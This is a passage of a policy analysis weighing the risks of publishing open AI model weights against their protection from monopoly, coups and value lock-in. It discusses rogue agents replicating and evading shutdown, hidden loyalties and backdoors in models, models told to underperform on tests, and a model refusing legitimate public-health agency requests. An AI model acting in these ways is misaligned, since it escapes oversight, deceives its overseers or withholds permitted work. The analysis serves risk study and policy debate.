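Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, considers rogue AI a real concern but doubts that a misaligned open model would gain much power by spreading across the internet. He worries more about AI systems that influential institutions deploy. Neither scenario has happened yet. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists full escape and "insider infiltration" as hypothetical, whereas AI systems have already broken into networks and broken out of test environments.

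The hardware results support Ngo. Zhou and Freeman ran a small model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced only 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, 100,000 tokens of work would take three days. A million boxes could run about 67,000 copies of the model, each that slow. By contrast, an agent inside a finance ministry would have fast chips, confidential files and officials who act on its advice.

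His argument is about power, though, so it is stronger under the power-concentration definition than under the mass-misuse one. A worm can disrupt hospitals even if its operators, human or otherwise, don't control anything. An agent that got hold of data-centre chips also wouldn't be slow.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that even if open models became dangerous, the threat of takeover would be limited. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models were aligned, they could use that time to warn people and prepare defences, and he expects defenders to have the advantage even afterwards.

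That is a large condition, and Alexander himself says that nobody yet knows how to align AI. The lead may also be shorter than six months, since Epoch AI puts the average at about four. A warning helps only if it leads to repairs, and many household devices never receive an update. Meanwhile, Zhou and Freeman expect a replicating model to double its numbers in days. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, ten would become more than a million within 51 days, provided enough vulnerable devices existed. Alexander's argument works best if people secure the devices during the lead, before any dangerous open model exists.

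### Observations that should change the decision

The measurements so far don't justify assuming that every capable open-weight model will go out of control. Three results would justify it, particularly if one model produced all of them.

The first is working reliably for long periods without help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that autonomous replication would require a model to complete tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5, the leading model at the time, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people a little over two hours. Newer models manage much longer tasks, so this barrier is weakening. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Testers should count how often a model recovers from setbacks, because an agent that fails once a week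 and can't recover won't keep running for long.

An agent's ability to earn money matters because small improvements in it can have large effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy of an agent costs $100 a day to run and starts with $300 in reserve, and that setting up another copy costs $300.

| Earnings per copy per day | What happens | Share of copies that defenders must shut down each day to stop growth |
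|---|---|---|
| $95 | The reserve runs out after 60 days | None |
| $110 | The number of copies doubles every 30 days | About 2.3% |
| $130 | The number of copies doubles every 10 days | About 6.7% |

A 16% rise in earnings, from $95 to $110, turns an agent that dies out into one that multiplies. In practice, the copies would compete for the same work, which would slow their growth. But a test that showed only a steady rise in earnings would miss the point at which they exceeded costs. Evaluators should therefore report what an agent earns after paying for its own computing.

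The last column depends on evading shutdown. A model that people can find and turn off quickly may never spread, even if it earns a lot of money. The UK institute found models weakest at this stage in 2025, so a clear improvement there would be more alarming than another gain in their ability to buy computing power. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of any authority that could enforce a shutdown across many organisations' systems. Better security on cheap devices would help, as would an agreement among cloud companies to act on each other's reports.

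A developer who saw all three abilities in its own model, after fine-tuning it as a determined user would, should not publish the weights unless an equally capable model was already public. Finding only one of the abilities is a reason for more testing, especially for small models. Companies that keep their weights private may provide the earliest warning. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026. If it finds that agents inside those companies could keep a rogue deployment going against serious efforts to stop it, open-weight models might have the same ability roughly four to seven months later, based on the lag that the UK institute measured for hacking.

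## Estimating the effect on corporate monopoly

Anyone judging a release has to weigh these dangers against the protection it may give from concentrated power. Corporate monopoly is the easiest form to study, because AI companies publish their prices and researchers can count who buys what. It is also the mildest form, so most of the evidence is about money and only some of it bears on catastrophe.

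### How published weights weaken a monopoly

A company with a closed model decides who may sell it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in November 2025 customers could get OpenAI's GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, while 16 companies, called hosts, offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. Hosts run the model on their own or rented chips and charge by the token. None of them paid for the training, so competition can push the price down towards the cost of running the model.

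Cheap hosts then limit what closed firms can charge, just as the open model limited what the closed supplier could charge the hospitals in the earlier example.

Customers can also switch hosts and keep the same model, or run the weights themselves. In June 2026, shortly before the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the company introduced a mandatory 30-day data retention policy for the model's users. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, sudden changes like this made developers doubt whether they could safely build on any single closed supplier.

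New companies can start from published weights instead of training a model from scratch. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a platform where developers buy access to models from many companies. By December 2025 it had listed models from 85 creators, and 75 of them made open models. The number of closed-model creators had stayed at ten since April.

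Competition among hosts is uneven, though. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 hosts, up from 27 about a year earlier, but they concentrate on a few popular models. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, and 137 had only one. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that hosts' prices for the same model and task differed by up to 8.8 times, and that their accuracy on harder tasks could differ by tens of percentage points. Price did not predict accuracy, so a buyer has to test the hosts. A hospital without engineers to do this will probably use the cloud company it already knows.

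### Whether closed firms feel the pressure

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score on an index of ability. Closed firms mostly don't cut their prices when a good open model appears, which suggests that open models don't put a tight ceiling on prices. Closed firms tend to keep a model at its launch price and release its successor at about the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Weighted by usage, closed-model prices changed in 0.9% of weeks and open-model prices in 10.5%. Large customers may get private discounts that these list prices don't include.

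Closed firms do compete by offering better models for the same money. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Mozilla measures a 50-fold fall over three years and attributes it largely to open-weight releases (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*). The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* suggests another cause, that closed firms are putting growth ahead of short-term profit.

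The clearest case of an open model forcing prices down comes from China. In May 2024 DeepSeek published a cheap model, and within weeks Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices, in some cases to zero. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) identifies that month as the point when competition replaced technology as the main force speeding up the fall in prices. Even here, open weights were not the only cause, because ByteDance launched a very cheap closed model the same month.

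Du also finds that the market has become less concentrated. The usual measure is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000. The score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the difference between two equal firms and five. That is still above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Some of the fall surely came from closed firms such as Google and Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

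Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, estimates that buyers would spend $350 million to $1.23 billion more without open models. That is only 1% to 3.5% of the $35.1 billion that he and Yue use as the size of the market in 2025. The true benefit of open models is probably larger, because the estimate moves their users to closed models without counting any price rise that closed firms might try once the open ones were gone.

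### A third of the work for 4% of the money

In 2026 Mozilla announced that open models do roughly a third of real-world AI work and earn 4% of the revenue. The one-third figure covers only tokens that pass through OpenRouter, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026), and OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market.

The two figures also seem to come from different periods. Nagle and Yue found that open models had 20.67% of OpenRouter's tokens and 4.18% of its revenue between May and September 2025, and Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives Mozilla's figures as 20% and 4%. Nagle and Yue observed that open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones. At those prices, a fifth of the tokens would bring in about 4% of the revenue, and a third would bring in about 7%.

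Open models' share of tokens changes quickly. It fell in late 2025, when developers took up a cheap closed coding model from xAI, but the investor Tunguz put it at 69.1% in a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter. He adds that open models still account for only a fraction of all AI work. OpenRouter's data overstates the use of open models because its customers like to switch between models, but it also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines.

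Open models earn a low share of revenue partly because they compete successfully on price. For concentrated power, though, revenue matters more than token share, because it pays for chips, staff, lobbying and the next model. Nearly all of it still goes to closed firms, and spending on Vercel is similarly skewed toward them.

Customers have several reasons to stay with closed models. Nagle lists the cost of switching, trust in well-known brands, contracts that give legal assurances, and unease about Chinese models. He advises the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter. He thinks buyers are wasting a lot of money, and he and Yue put the possible saving at $24.8 billion a year, but they judge quality by benchmarks, which may miss what customers pay for. Carey cites a demanding test of agents on which GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%, so the open model failed nearly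 twice as often. Running an open model also takes work. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. The payments company Stripe cut its costs by 73% when it switched, but it has plenty of engineers.

### One insurer's bill

Suppose an insurer spends $1 million a month on a closed model released in January. Four months later, at the end of April, an equally good open model comes out at a sixth of the price. The amounts are invented, but the price gap is about what Nagle and Yue found.

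| What happens from May | Cost, January to April | Cost, May to December | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open rival appears | $4.0m | $8.0m | $12.0m |
| The insurer stays and the supplier keeps its price | $4.0m | $8.0m | $12.0m |
| The insurer stays and the supplier cuts its price by a fifth | $4.0m | $6.4m | $10.4m |
| The insurer moves 30% of its work to the open model | $4.0m | $6.0m | $10.0m |
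| The insurer moves all its work | $4.0m | $1.3m | $5.3m |

The insurer would gain most by moving all its work, but few companies do that. If moving 30% of the work costs $1 million in engineers' time, that cost cancels half of the $2 million saving in the first year. If the lag were eight months instead of four, the saving would be $1 million and the insurer would only break even.

An open rival can also save the insurer money by discouraging the supplier from raising its price. If the supplier would otherwise have raised its price by a quarter in May, the insurer would have paid $14 million. The rival then saves the insurer $2 million even if the insurer never uses it, as long as the supplier believes the insurer could switch. The supplier may also release a better model in May, and the insurer would then have to decide whether the improvement is worth six times the price. It probably isn't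 for sorting claims, but it may be for writing complicated software.

### Who owns the chips

In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei argued that AI "structurally" concentrates power. His reason is the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more training compute. Open weights help somewhat, he wrote, but they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware makers.

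Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is hard to fault. If two companies use the same open model and one has 100 times as many chips, it can run 100 times as many copies to serve customers, design drugs or improve its own AI. Free weights therefore don't make the two companies equal, and the number of copies matters more as AI does more work without people.

Critics who don't sell closed models had made a related argument two years earlier. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and adapt a model, but argue that it doesn't give them the chips, data or labour needed to build one. That labour includes the work of the many people, often poorly paid, who label data and rate answers. Large companies can even gain from openness, because outsiders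 improve their software for free and get used to working with their tools. The paper concludes that openness alone won't undo the concentration of power in AI. Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal, and West helps to lead the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

Both arguments apply more strongly to building models than to using them. The market for renting chips is more competitive than the market for renting one firm's model. Demirer and colleagues find that most closed models have a single seller, and that where there are several, they charge almost the same. Someone with the weights of an open model can move them from Amazon's chips to Google's or a smaller specialist's. That is more choice than most closed models offer, though the count of 90 hosts overstates it, since some may rent from the same few cloud companies and many depend on Nvidia's chips.

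Evans also points out in *Ways to think about token pricing* that some jobs already work well on a small, old model running on a company's own computers or on a phone. Most customers don't buy the best model anyway. In December 2025, about nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 0.6 or less on the ability index, when the best scored over 0.7. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million tokens, while people trying to improve their search rankings paid $1.40. So open weights protect a translator or a small shop fairly well, but they protect much less against a company whose advantage comes from running the best models on an enormous scale.

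Control could also move from the models to the software around them. Mozilla thinks the most important layer is now the harness, the software that decides what an AI system can see, remember and do. Changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model. A company that owned the harness everybody used could keep much of its power even if every model were free.

### Who keeps publishing

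Open models protect against monopoly only while somebody pays for new ones. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. They estimated that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. Developers must therefore be publishing for longer-term reasons, which a new chief executive or a bad year can change.

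The supply of open models also depends heavily on China. Carey reports that Chinese models get more than 60% of the traffic to the ten most-used models on OpenRouter. Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded on Hugging Face in February 2026, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million. Chinese government policy explicitly promotes open releases. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks the Chinese labs probably get state support but outsiders can't tell how much. If the policy changed, or a few companies decided to charge for their best models, much of the supply could stop.

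Customers would keep the weights they already had, because a release can't be undone. But an open model that was four months behind the newest closed model when its sponsor stopped releasing new versions would be sixteen months behind a year later. It could still sort documents cheaply, while putting almost no pressure on the price of the newest closed model.

### Who pays for the next frontier model

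An argument attributed to Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is that free weights may eliminate the profits that fund frontier training. Training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars (Konwinski, 2026, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*). Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until an equally good open model appears, after which it earns nothing. With a four-month lead, the developer makes $1 billion. With a two-month lead, it loses $1 billion, and it would not have trained the model had it expected this. Open models might also suffer if their makers distil closed models, since they are then, in Artzi's words, "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

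Closed firms have kept their returns so far. In the first half of 2025, open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed models on a test of graduate-level science, yet closed models earned more than 95% of the revenue on OpenRouter that summer. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May. The assumption that earnings fall to zero when a rival appears is clearly wrong today, but it could become more accurate if switching models gets easier, as supporters of open models want.

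People who expect the next generation of models to help people engineer pandemics may welcome a lower return on training if it means nobody can afford to train those models for a while. But a lower return could also increase monopoly power, because the only developers left might be those that don't need a model to pay for itself, such as Google, which has advertising income, or a government. Free weights could then leave frontier models in fewer hands while making less capable models cheap.

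### When market power becomes a catastrophe

Under the power-concentration definition, market power becomes a catastrophe only when nobody can undo it. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil, but the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. The East India Company ruled a large part of India with its own army, but the British government took over its territories in 1858. In both cases, a state was strong enough to undo the company's power.

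AI could remove that safeguard, and the idea now comes up outside science fiction. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Anthropic denied it outright, and that Amodei said AI's tendency to concentrate economic power was very different from leaving only one or a few companies. Baker's remark is hearsay and shouldn't count as evidence of anyone's plans.

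A company crosses the line when no rival can catch up, its customers can't manage without it, and the government can't enforce laws against it. Some of this would be visible in advance. If the company's models do the research that keeps it ahead, its lead should grow from one release to the next. If tax offices and courts run on its models, we can ask officials how long it would take to replace the models. If it ignores an expensive court ruling without consequences, that is strong evidence that the government can't enforce laws against it.

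Open weights help most by making governments less dependent on AI companies. If a tax office can run an open model on its own computers, the state can enforce a ruling against its main AI supplier without shutting down its own work. The model only has to be good enough for the job, but the state needs chips to run it. A government with its own AI may abuse it, which is a separate danger.

Any numbers here are guesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one company comes to dominate AI over the next twenty years, and a 5% chance that its dominance then becomes irreversible, for a total risk of 0.5%. If open weights cut these chances to 8% and 4%, the total falls to 0.32%. If Amodei is right that compute decides the matter, open weights might cut the first chance only to 9.5% and leave the second unchanged, for a total of 0.475%. Prices and market shares are evidence about the first chance,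 but nobody has measured the second, and a small error in it would outweigh everything known about the first.

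## Estimating the effect on state capture and value lock-in

Whether published weights make a lasting takeover less likely depends on how the takeover would happen. A tax office that runs its own AI depends less on the company that built it, but a president could use the same independence to replace officials who might refuse an illegal order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. AI systems might obey a single leader, they might be secretly loyal to somebody, or a few people might have decisive abilities that nobody else has.

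All three routes assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as designing weapons, planning and hacking. No system was close to this when the analysis appeared in April 2025, though AI's hacking ability has grown quickly since then. The first two routes also require governments or armies to use AI widely.

### An army that obeys one person

The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An army of AI systems that obeyed one leader would not refuse such an order.

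This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes robots into service and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. Some would then obey an illegal order. A leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army either, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

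Publishing weights does not change who commands an army, and citizens with a copy of the world's best model would still lack military hardware such as drones. Publication may even help a country's leader, who can train the model to obey him without having to persuade a supplier. Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to write similar limits into government contracts. But fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and a government can download published weights without signing a contract.

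The direct remedies for this route are rules about armies. Forethought suggests that no one person should control enough military AI for a coup, that large operations should need approval from several people, and that autonomous weapons should have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. These rules are equally useful whether the weights are public or private.

### Hidden loyalties

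An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. He could tell the company's AI systems to build loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass that loyalty to the next until one of the models was running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until something triggers it. Secretly building such a loyalty into a prominent model would have been very hard in 2025, but it would become easier once AI did most of the development work and few employees were left to notice.

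Publishing a model's weights lets thousands of outsiders look for hidden behaviour. This matters because Forethought fears that auditors will have too little access to the insides of models. But auditors also need the training data, which usually stays private. Cryptographers cited by Forethought have also shown that, in some simple models, a developer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. The biggest limit on inspection is that outsiders can examine only the published model, while a defence ministry will probably run a private one or its own modified version.

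If a government office runs a published model unchanged, an inspector could confirm this with a fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from a model's weights and that changes if any of the weights change. Forethought recommends that developers store fingerprints to detect tampering. If the fingerprint of the office's copy matched that of the public file, everything outsiders had learned about the public model would apply to the office's copy. The check requires the office to let the inspector in, and it no longer works once the office fine-tunes its model.

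Forethought also wants armies to use AI from several independent developers, so that corrupting one model would not be enough to carry out a coup. Open models make it cheaper to find a second or third supplier. But if three contractors all build on the same open model, a loyalty hidden in that model ends up in all three of their systems.

### Exclusive access

The best argument for release is that it could prevent a few people from having abilities that no one else has. A small group with far better hacking, weapons research or political strategy than anyone else might be able to overpower or outmanoeuvre a government. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same abilities, different groups could keep each other in check.

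An open model provides this protection only if it is close to the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag measures the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally good open one, but companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. If a company has a model to itself for three months before releasing it as a closed service, and an equally good open model appears four months after that, people who rely on open models are seven months behind the company's staff. If AI later takes over AI research and progress becomes five times as fast, while the delays stay the same, those seven months will contain as much progress as 35 months do now, and open models will provide less protection.

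People with exclusive access to a model could also hide their advantage by instructing it to do badly on tests, so that outsiders would not know how far behind they were. A government could merge the leading developers into one project and forbid it to publish anything. Forethought advises against such a merger unless other risks make it necessary. Even when everybody has the same weights, whoever owns more chips can do more with them.

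### Sharing without publishing

Forethought accepts that some abilities are too dangerous for the public, but says that no single group should ever be the only one to have them. Who should get access depends on the ability.

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise company staff, auditors, all political parties and trusted foreign governments |
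| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, under monitoring, then more people |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, and outside auditors and evaluators |
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

A developer can't follow this table by publishing weights, because the weights contain all of a model's abilities. Someone who downloads a model for its political strategy also gets its hacking skill, and can remove any refusals meant to restrict that skill. A closed service can offer the public one ability and withhold another, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with hacking.

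Publishing weights protects more reliably against exclusive access than controlled sharing does, because whoever shares a model can later stop, while nobody can withdraw published weights. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it thinks some would be harder to remove, such as terms of service that a government cannot change alone. However, publication also gives terrorists the same model. Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 involved both effects.

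### The order that switched off Fable 5

An export control directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic says that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this technique found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. This account comes only from Anthropic, whose product had just been taken off the market. However, the company had argued for years that governments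 should be able to block unsafe models, and it repeated this in the statement, adding that the process should be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

The suspension shows how few people a government needs to reach to cut off access to a model. One letter to one company removed a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, without a public hearing and, if Anthropic is right, without good evidence. The suspension was temporary and gave nobody permanent control, so it was not state capture, but a government that wanted to keep the best AI from its opponents could send a similar letter.

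### The dispute over surveillance and weapons

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the other case. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

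Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons, an objection that better models could remove, but it called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It also told the Department of War that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If so, a promise to use AI only lawfully would protect Americans less than it seems to.

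On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he might declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were at odds, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

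The government's best argument was that an army should not depend on a supplier that can veto its decisions. An under secretary said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said that its limits concerned broad areas of use. The company could not enforce those limits anyway, because they existed only in the contract and it could not see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down.

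In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence contracts by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court applied a different law, which covers risks from "any person", not only from an adversary. The majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, while the dissenting judge thought that this law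 required malicious intent too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it. If the ruling stands, the government may be able to use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Developers who see what happened to Anthropic might not ask for any restrictions.

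### What an open model would have changed

Suppose that Anthropic had published the weights of the models in both disputes.

| Who | Fable 5 suspension | Dispute with the Department of War |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People with their own copies carry on, but hosting companies might have to cut off some customers | Contractors could use the model without dealing with Anthropic, unless the department forbade the model itself |
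| The state | It can't withdraw the model, even in a real emergency | It can use the model for anything without asking |
| The developer | It can't switch the model off or repair copies already downloaded | It has no contract to refuse |

Releasing a model's weights can make it harder for a state to take AI away from people but easier for it to use AI against them. Open weights would have protected users from the government in June. In February they would have freed the government from the developer's control, and Americans worried about surveillance would have gained nothing from having a copy of the model.

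It is doubtful that Anthropic's refusal did much to protect anyone. Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Anthropic said its two limits had not affected a single government mission. But because the company refused, newspapers reported the disagreement, judges examined it, and Americans learned that their government would not accept a contract that ruled out mass surveillance by AI. If the department had downloaded a model instead, there would have been no negotiation to report.

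Some protection already existed during the June suspension because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 that month. It was less capable than the best closed models but good enough for many customers. Publishing Fable 5 would have added only the difference between the two models, and anyone with work to finish that week probably needed a working model more than the best one.

### Values that nobody can change

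Forethought suggests that a coup leader could lock in his values by using AI systems to preserve and pursue his goals far into the future. Open weights prevent that only to the extent that they help prevent the coup.

Value lock-in can also happen slowly, without a coup. AI companies write rules about what their models will discuss, how they present disputed questions and which requests they refuse. As people get more of their information from a few models, a few companies' rules shape what billions of people can ask or read. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. A student who gets a similar refusal can't have it fixed that way, and may never notice a slanted answer.

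These rules could become locked in if a few companies supplied models to schools, newspapers and government offices, most new writing came from those models, and later models were trained on that writing. People would then judge the rules using ideas the rules had helped to form.

Somebody also has to interpret the rules, and Forethought finds a danger in each way of doing it. If models follow what a rule's writers meant, the writers gain too much power, because their intentions may not be clear to anyone else. If models defer to a committee, the committee could use the models to take over. If models rely on the text alone, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought advises testing rules and models on as many strange cases as possible, and letting users read the rules.

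Open weights let people remove restrictions that a government has imposed on a model. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained the model to answer them and published the result. Outsiders could not have done this to a closed model. A government or company that later changes its rules also can't erase the versions already published.

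But the thousands of modified models are less varied than they seem, because most descend from a few families, such as Qwen and Llama, and inherit their choice of training data. Refusals are easy to remove because they are easy to notice. An emphasis or omission that runs through the training data is harder to find, and the person modifying the model may have the same blind spot. Most people also never change default settings. If 95% of two billion users kept the standard models, a hundred million would still use something else. That is probably enough to preserve other views but might not be enough to change the rules for everyone.

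Having many modified models therefore makes lock-in harder but does not prevent it. They help most when they come from different makers, are trained on different data, and are legal to use. A law requiring every phone and school to run an approved model would remove this protection even if nobody recalled the released weights.

### Governments that already repress people

Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could let them enforce laws selectively against opponents and watch far more people. Suppose each person in a city of 10 million sends 30 messages a day, each about 50 tokens long. If one police officer can read 5,000 messages a day, reading them all would take 60,000 officers. A model could read them for about $2,550 a day at $0.17 per million tokens, the average price translation customers paid on OpenRouter.

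A small model well behind the frontier is probably good enough to help a secret police force, whereas an open model must be close to the frontier to protect against exclusive access to the best models. An old open model can therefore remain useful to secret police long after it has stopped limiting the power of anyone who has a better one.

A licence will not prevent a state from using released weights in ways the developer prohibits. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. It is unclear how well the tool worked. A developer that kept its weights private could at least have looked for such users and closed their accounts.

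The marginal harm is smaller than the example suggests, though, because suitable models are already public and China makes its own. A new release mainly helps poorer dictatorships that have no AI industry, and only if it can do something existing open models can't. Open models also help people under such governments. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but someone there can run an open model on a laptop without a company recording their questions.

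The most dangerous model may be one that a government or company keeps secret, as Amodei argues about authoritarian states. Releasing an open model would not reveal the secret one or match its abilities. Spies, whistleblowers, inspections and chip controls would do more to counter this threat, and Forethought wants developers to disclose the abilities of models they use only internally.

### A rough estimate

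The table gives invented probabilities that a small group achieves a lasting takeover over twenty years. The first column of figures is for a world with no good open models. The others are for worlds where open models are either close to the frontier or more than a year behind it.

| Route | No good open models | Open models near the frontier | Open models far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
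| Hidden loyalties | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Exclusive access | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Total | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

Adding the rows is crude, because exclusive access makes it easier both to obtain an obedient army and to hide loyalties in it. The first row rises slightly in both cases because a leader with open weights no longer needs a willing supplier. With these guesses, open models near the frontier reduce the danger by an eighth, while those far behind increase it slightly. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from obedient armies should expect even the best open model to increase it slightly.

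## Placing danger and protection on one timeline

In the rough estimate of takeover risk, only open models close to the frontier reduced the risk, and those are also the open models that would help an attacker most. The coincidence claim is that open weights protect most against concentrated power exactly when they are most dangerous. If it is true, a developer can't publish weights that protect people without publishing weights that endanger them.

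The reasoning is that both effects come from the same abilities. A model that can carry out a long software project and recover when a step fails is useful to a company that wants to leave an expensive supplier, and to a gang that wants to break into a water utility. A model too weak to help the gang is probably too weak to worry the supplier. Meta's Llama 2, published in July 2023, fits the pattern. Its largest version scored about 13 points below GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Nobody has traced a mass killing to Llama 2, and it did little to hold OpenAI back.

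In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), the academics Asawa and Gonzalez wrote that weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but leave power consolidated. They also expect regulators to refuse open models as good as the best closed ones, because nobody can enforce safeguards on published weights and the US government already restricts the most capable closed models, even with their safeguards. If they are right on both counts, governments won't allow the only open models that could protect people from concentrated power.

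### Two yardsticks

Danger and protection depend on different things, so the coincidence claim is wrong to treat capability as a single quantity. Danger depends on what a public model can do in absolute terms and on the defences people have built against it. The same attack on a hospital does as much harm whether the attackers used the best model in the world or the twentieth best. Protection depends mostly on how the public model compares with others, because it can check a dominant firm or a plotting general only if it is nearly as capable as the models they have.

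Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar distinction for policy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She separates "frontier targets", which concern the best models at any time, from "fixed-capability targets", such as keeping terrorists from an AI that could help them engineer smallpox. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, and a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

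Danger can also fall while the models stay the same. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent, such as screening DNA orders.

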